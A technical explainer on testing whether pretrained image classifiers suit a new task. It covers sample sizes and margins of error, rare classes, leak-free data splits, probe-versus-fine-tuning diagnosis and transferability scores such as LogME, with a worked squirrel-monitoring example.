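The most reliable way is to label a small sample of images from the intended use and test the unadapted model on them. Two hundred images are often enough to show that a model is clearly good enough or clearly not. If the model isn't good enough, a linear probe and a short fine-tuning run usually show what kind of adaptation would help. Some scores predict performance from very few labels or without fine-tuning, but they are less dependable and save little work.

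### How many test images?

A model that does well on public datasets may still need adaptation. *Are Foundation Models Ready for Industrial Defect Recognition?* (Baeuerle, Khanna and colleagues, 2025) found that several general models did well on public images but all failed on real industrial ones. A sawmill should therefore test a model on its own boards, picked at random from several weeks of production and including clean ones, and decide beforehand what accuracy it needs.

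If a model gets a share p of n independent images right, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 80% accuracy on 200 images, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/200) = 0.055, or 5.5 percentage points, so the true accuracy is probably between 74.5% and 85.5%. This range is narrow enough to tell whether the model is accurate enough if the mill needs 70% or 90%, but not if it needs 80%. Halving the margin takes four times as many images.

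The formula is unreliable for small samples and high scores. If a model gets 20 out of 20 images right, the formula gives a margin of zero. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) reports simulations in which some of these "95%" intervals contained the true value at most 60% of the time. A simple correction is to add two right and two wrong answers before using the formula. The score then becomes 22 out of 24, and the interval starts at about 81%.

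Anglin studied text classifiers, but the arithmetic is the same for images. These are the numbers of test cases needed for a given 95% margin with the corrected formula:

| Expected score | ±10 points | ±5 points | ±2.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78 | 320 | 1,288 |
| 80% | 61 | 245 | 983 |
| 90% | 40 | 145 | 562 |
| 95% | 31 | 93 | 314 |

*Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that scores that average over classes, such as macro F1, need more images than scores that pool all cases. It found that reliable intervals took from a few dozen to several thousand cases across 24 medical tasks.

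### Rare classes need their own samples

When measuring recall for a class, n counts only the images of that class. In the sawmill data, 96 of about 43,000 defects are blue stains, so a random sample of 200 defects would probably contain none. Finding 40 blue stains by random sampling would mean labelling about 18,000 defects.

It is much cheaper to have staff set aside every example of blue stain they notice over a few months. They shouldn't use the model to find these examples, because the collection would then leave out the ones the model misses. The mill still needs the random sample to measure false alarms.

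A large test set can still contain too few images of the most important class to measure performance on it. Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, adapted DeepFaune, an open classifier for European wildlife, to British species, partly to distinguish native red squirrels from invasive grey ones. The main test set had 20,212 images, but only three showed red squirrels, all from one burst of photographs. The adapted models labelled all three as grey. Even if the three images had been independent, that result would be compatible with a true recall of more than 50% for red squirrels.

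### Keep each site or camera on one side of the split

Images from the same burst, board or patient resemble each other, so they provide less information than the same number of independent images. If each group has B images and ρ measures how strongly the model's errors go together within a group (from 0 to 1), the effective number of images is roughly:

n / (1 + ρ(B − 1))

If the 200 test images come from 20 bursts of ten and ρ is 0.5, they provide about as much information as 36 independent images, and the margin of error at 80% accuracy grows from 5.5 to 13 percentage points.

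In Fergus's results, the unadapted DeepFaune was 2.6 points more accurate than the first adapted version on broad labels such as "squirrel". Resampling whole bursts gave an interval of 1.8 to 3.3 points for this lead. Resampling by contributor, a rough stand-in for location, gave a much wider interval of −0.2 to 4.6, so the lead might not hold at new sites.

When related images are in both the training and test sets, shortcuts such as recognising the place or occasion can also raise the score. *Environmental sensor readings in two crop disease image datasets identify the session* (2026) describes a classifier that used only sensor readings recorded with the images. On one dataset, its macro F1 was 88.5 with a random split, but 65.3 when no series of images was in both sets. The inflation is sometimes modest. In *Monitoring Unplanned Construction Using Satellite Change Detection* (2026), scores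 were higher with random splits than with splits by scene in only 20 of 30 repetitions.

A leaky split can also make the wrong option look best. *Forward-Facing Near-Infrared Adds Little to Colour for Farm-Machinery Traversability* (Kang, 2026) studied whether farm vehicles need a near-infrared camera as well as a colour one. The dataset's own split keeps each recording on one side, but different recordings revisit the same fields. With that split, near-infrared seemed better at detecting the edges of rice paddies, but the advantage disappeared when Kang kept each field on one side of the split. Two other apparent benefits of the second camera appeared at one held-out site but reversed at another. With only a few sites, it is therefore better to hold out each in turn than to rely on one.

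Splitting images by filename or date may still leave copies of training images in the test set. Fergus's test images came from a separate citizen-science project, yet 1,039 of the original 21,640 were exact copies of images in the training archive. Fergus removed every burst that contained a copy. Comparing file hashes finds exact copies in minutes, but not resized ones.

### Diagnosing the cause of failure

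If the unadapted model falls short, the next step is to train a linear probe and briefly fine-tune a copy of the model on the same labels, then test all three on the same images. The probe does not use the class names, and only fine-tuning can change the model's features.

*LeVLJEPA* (2026) compares three ways of training a model on images and text. The models differed in zero-shot accuracy, but linear probes on their features scored between 65.4% and 66.3% on ImageNet. The image features were about equally good, so the zero-shot gap came from how well the models matched images with text. *Infra-Bench CLS* (2026), a test of satellite models, measures what updating the features adds by comparing fine-tuning with a probe.

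| Zero-shot | Linear probe | Fine-tuning | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Similar | Similar | No serious problem | Use the model as it is |
| Poor | Good | Similar to probe | The names don't match the features | The probe, or better names |
| Poor | Poor | Good | The features lack the necessary detail | Fine-tuning, or a specialist model |
| Poor | Poor | Poor | Too few labels, inconsistent labels or missing image detail | Check the labels and resolution first |
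| Good | Poor | Poor | Too few labels to train on | Keep the zero-shot model |

When all three methods do poorly, a second expert can do a quick check by labeling 50 of the images without seeing the first set of labels. If the experts often disagree, more training won't help until they agree on definitions. If all three methods do well on images from familiar cameras but badly on images from new ones, the likely cause is domain shift, and labeling images from more cameras will probably help more than labeling extra images from the old ones.

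A poor probe result is weaker evidence than a good one. According to *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), a weak result from probes on averaged features doesn't prove that the information is absent. One can try features from individual patches or an earlier layer before concluding that the model lacks it. The paper's control is to train the probe many times on randomly shuffled labels. If the real score isn't higher than nearly all the shuffled ones, the probe has probably learned nothing.

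Small differences in accuracy between the three methods may be due to chance. Suppose that, out of 200 test images, fine-tuning correctly classifies 20 that the probe gets wrong, and the probe correctly classifies 10 that fine-tuning gets wrong. Fine-tuning leads by 5 points, but the 95% margin of error on that lead is 5.3 points. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) estimates that showing a one-point gain in accuracy takes at least 4,000 test images.

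The types of error can also narrow down the cause. DeepFaune named the exact species in 56.5% of Fergus's images but scored 91.4% when broad labels such as "squirrel" counted as correct, so its main problem was its list of labels. The adapted versions, however, reported animals in 848 of 2,857 empty images. Neither a newer classifier, which left the same 848 errors, nor more species labels could fix this, because a separate detector had found the "animals" and the classifier had no "empty" label.

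### Predicting accuracy from one image per class

Vorster, Maniparambil and colleagues (2026), in *Underrepresented in Foundation Model Pretraining Data?*, tried to predict a CLIP-type model's zero-shot accuracy from a single labelled image per class. Their method works as follows:

1. GPT-5 Nano writes a caption for the image, and a language model then writes five plausible but wrong captions that describe similar-looking classes.
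2. The CLIP-type model computes the similarity between the image and these six captions, and between the image and six plain prompts, one with the right class name and five with others.
3. A ridge regression, which is a linear regression that keeps its weights small, converts the twelve similarities into a predicted accuracy.

They fitted the regression on 11 datasets and tested it on five others:

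| Dataset | Classes | Actual accuracy | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| African Food | 6 | 38.2% | 41.2% |
| Beans (leaf disease) | 3 | 39.8% | 26.1% |
| Food-101 | 101 | 83.8% | 74.4% |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 101 | 89.3% | 84.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 10 | 91.7% | 76.4% |

The correlation between predicted and actual accuracy is 0.96. The root-mean-square error is 10.4 points, compared with 24 points for predicting the five datasets' average every time. Writing the captions the method needs for African Food took 83 seconds and cost $0.006.

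The correlation is less impressive than it sounds because any method that separates the two low-accuracy datasets from the three high-accuracy ones will get a high correlation. With only five points, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.5 to nearly 1. The predicted accuracy for Beans is also lower than the 33% expected from guessing among three classes.

The captions may not add much either. The plain prompts alone had a correlation of 0.95, although their typical error was higher, at 15.0 points. Vorster and colleagues tested only an OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-400M. Other models would probably need their own regression because their similarity scores differ.

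Labelling a few more images is a strong alternative. Testing a model on about 23 random images estimates its accuracy with a typical error of 10.4 percentage points or less. For Food-101, one image per class gives 101 images, and counting the right answers on them would reduce the typical error to at most 5 points. The method is therefore most useful for tasks with few classes and almost no labels, where it can warn that a model is likely to do badly. It doesn't predict whether fine-tuning would help.

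### LogME and other transferability scores

Transferability scores rank pre-trained models by how well they are likely to do after fine-tuning, without fine-tuning them. A well-known example, *LogME* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2021), needs only labelled images and each model's frozen features. LEEP, an older score, needs the model's own label predictions, so it doesn't work for self-supervised models such as DINO.

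Let F be a table of D features for each of n images, and let y be 1 for images in a class and 0 for the rest. LogME measures how well a linear model with weights w explains y, averaged over all possible weights:

LogME = (1/n) · max over α, β of log ∫ p(w | α) · p(y | F, w, β) dw

Here α sets how small the weights should be, and β sets how closely the predictions should match the labels. The logarithm of the integral has an exact solution:

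(n/2) log β + (D/2) log α − (n/2) log 2π − (β/2)‖Fm − y‖² − (α/2)‖m‖² − ½ log|A|

where A = αI + βFᵀF and m = βA⁻¹Fᵀy. The vector m is the average of the weights that fit the data. The term with ‖Fm − y‖² penalises errors, the one with ‖m‖² penalises large weights, and log|A| penalises a fit that works only for a narrow range of weights. This matters because a linear model with more features than images can often fit even random labels perfectly. With several classes, the program computes the score for each and takes the average.

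You et al. tested LogME on 22 models and 17 tasks, and report that it was up to 3,000 times faster than fine-tuning. Later tests have had mixed results. Most use Kendall's tau, a rank correlation from −1 to 1, to measure how closely the predicted ranking of models matches the true one. *Analysis of Transferability Estimation Metrics for Surgical Phase Recognition* (2025) reports that LogME reached a tau of about 0.83 on recognising the stages of surgery in two datasets, which means it put about 92% of pairs of models in the right order.

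*How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric* (Singh, Hess and Vanschoren, 2025) reports a flaw in the usual tests of transferability scores. On a standard set of 11 older networks, the LogME score averaged 0.57 on a version of Kendall's tau that gives more weight to the top models. A fixed list, ordered roughly by model size and the same for every dataset, averaged 0.91. The list may benefit from hindsight, but its result shows that knowing which networks are generally strong was enough to do well on this test. When Singh and colleagues removed the larger versions of each design, no score they tested was reliable across datasets.

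The results are worse on medical images. In *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging*, Claßen, Sourget and colleagues (2026) compared seven scores, including LogME and LEEP, with actual fine-tuning results on eight datasets. Agreement was low even when the scores used all the training labels. Across random samples of about 27 breast ultrasound images each, LogME ranked a model pre-trained on blood cell images best in some and worst in another.

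Part of the problem is that the models may have no stable ranking to predict. The blood-cell model's rank after actual fine-tuning also varied, from third to tenth, depending on the training sample. On some tasks the models barely differed, so picking the wrong one would do little harm.

Even an accurate ranking of models wouldn't show whether the best one is good enough. A linear probe uses the same features and labels as LogME and gives an accuracy that the user can compare with the accuracy they need. A transferability score is mainly worth considering for narrowing down a very long list of models.

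### A worked example

Suppose a wildlife charity wants to map red and grey squirrels using cameras that take 100,000 images a year. It needs a model that identifies the right species in at least 85% of images. It would also like to operate traps for grey squirrels automatically, but only if the model mistakes fewer than 2% of red squirrels for grey ones. These requirements and the prices below are invented, but the accuracies come from Fergus.

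Without adaptation, DeepFaune scores 56.5% on exact species and SpeciesNet, a global wildlife classifier, scores 59.0%. Both are far below the 85% the charity needs. If it needed only broad groups, DeepFaune's 91.4% would be enough without adaptation.

The charity can test a commercial multimodal model on a few hundred labelled images for a few dollars. At half a cent per image, using it for every image would cost $500 a year. The charity couldn't train a probe on the model's features, or use the model in a woodland trap without a data connection.

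DeepFaune's weights are public, and Fergus's fine-tuned versions reached 88.8% and 90.6%. Training on 4,270 cropped animal images took 22 minutes, used less than 4 GB of graphics memory, and worked about as well as training on 42,719. The smaller runs also relied on 5,410 labelled validation crops, so the realistic total is 9,680. At ten seconds per crop and $20 an hour, labelling them would cost about $540, roughly the same as a year of the commercial model. The crops should come from many locations, as Fergus's did.

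Fergus's procedure first trains only a new final layer, which amounts to a linear probe, and then updates the last part of the network. The charity should record the accuracy after the first stage. If it is already above 85%, the second stage may be unnecessary.

The version that scored 90.6% started from a newer DeepFaune built on DINOv3, which Meta releases under its own licence. The older one, built on DINOv2, was 1.8 points less accurate overall, but the two were almost equal (90.5% and 90.6%) on images from contributors with no known overlap with the training data. If Meta's terms are a problem, the older model is good enough. The charity also has to check the DeepFaune and detector licences, which affect how it can share its own version.

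None of this shows that the model is safe to control a trap. To be 95% confident that it mistakes fewer than 2% of red squirrels for grey ones, the charity would need about 150 separate encounters with red squirrels, from many cameras, with no such mistakes. Until then, a person should check every image labelled as a squirrel. If squirrels are as common as in Fergus's test set, that means checking about 13,600 images a year, which would take 19 hours at five seconds each. The charity should therefore fine-tune the model for its map and leave the traps under human control.
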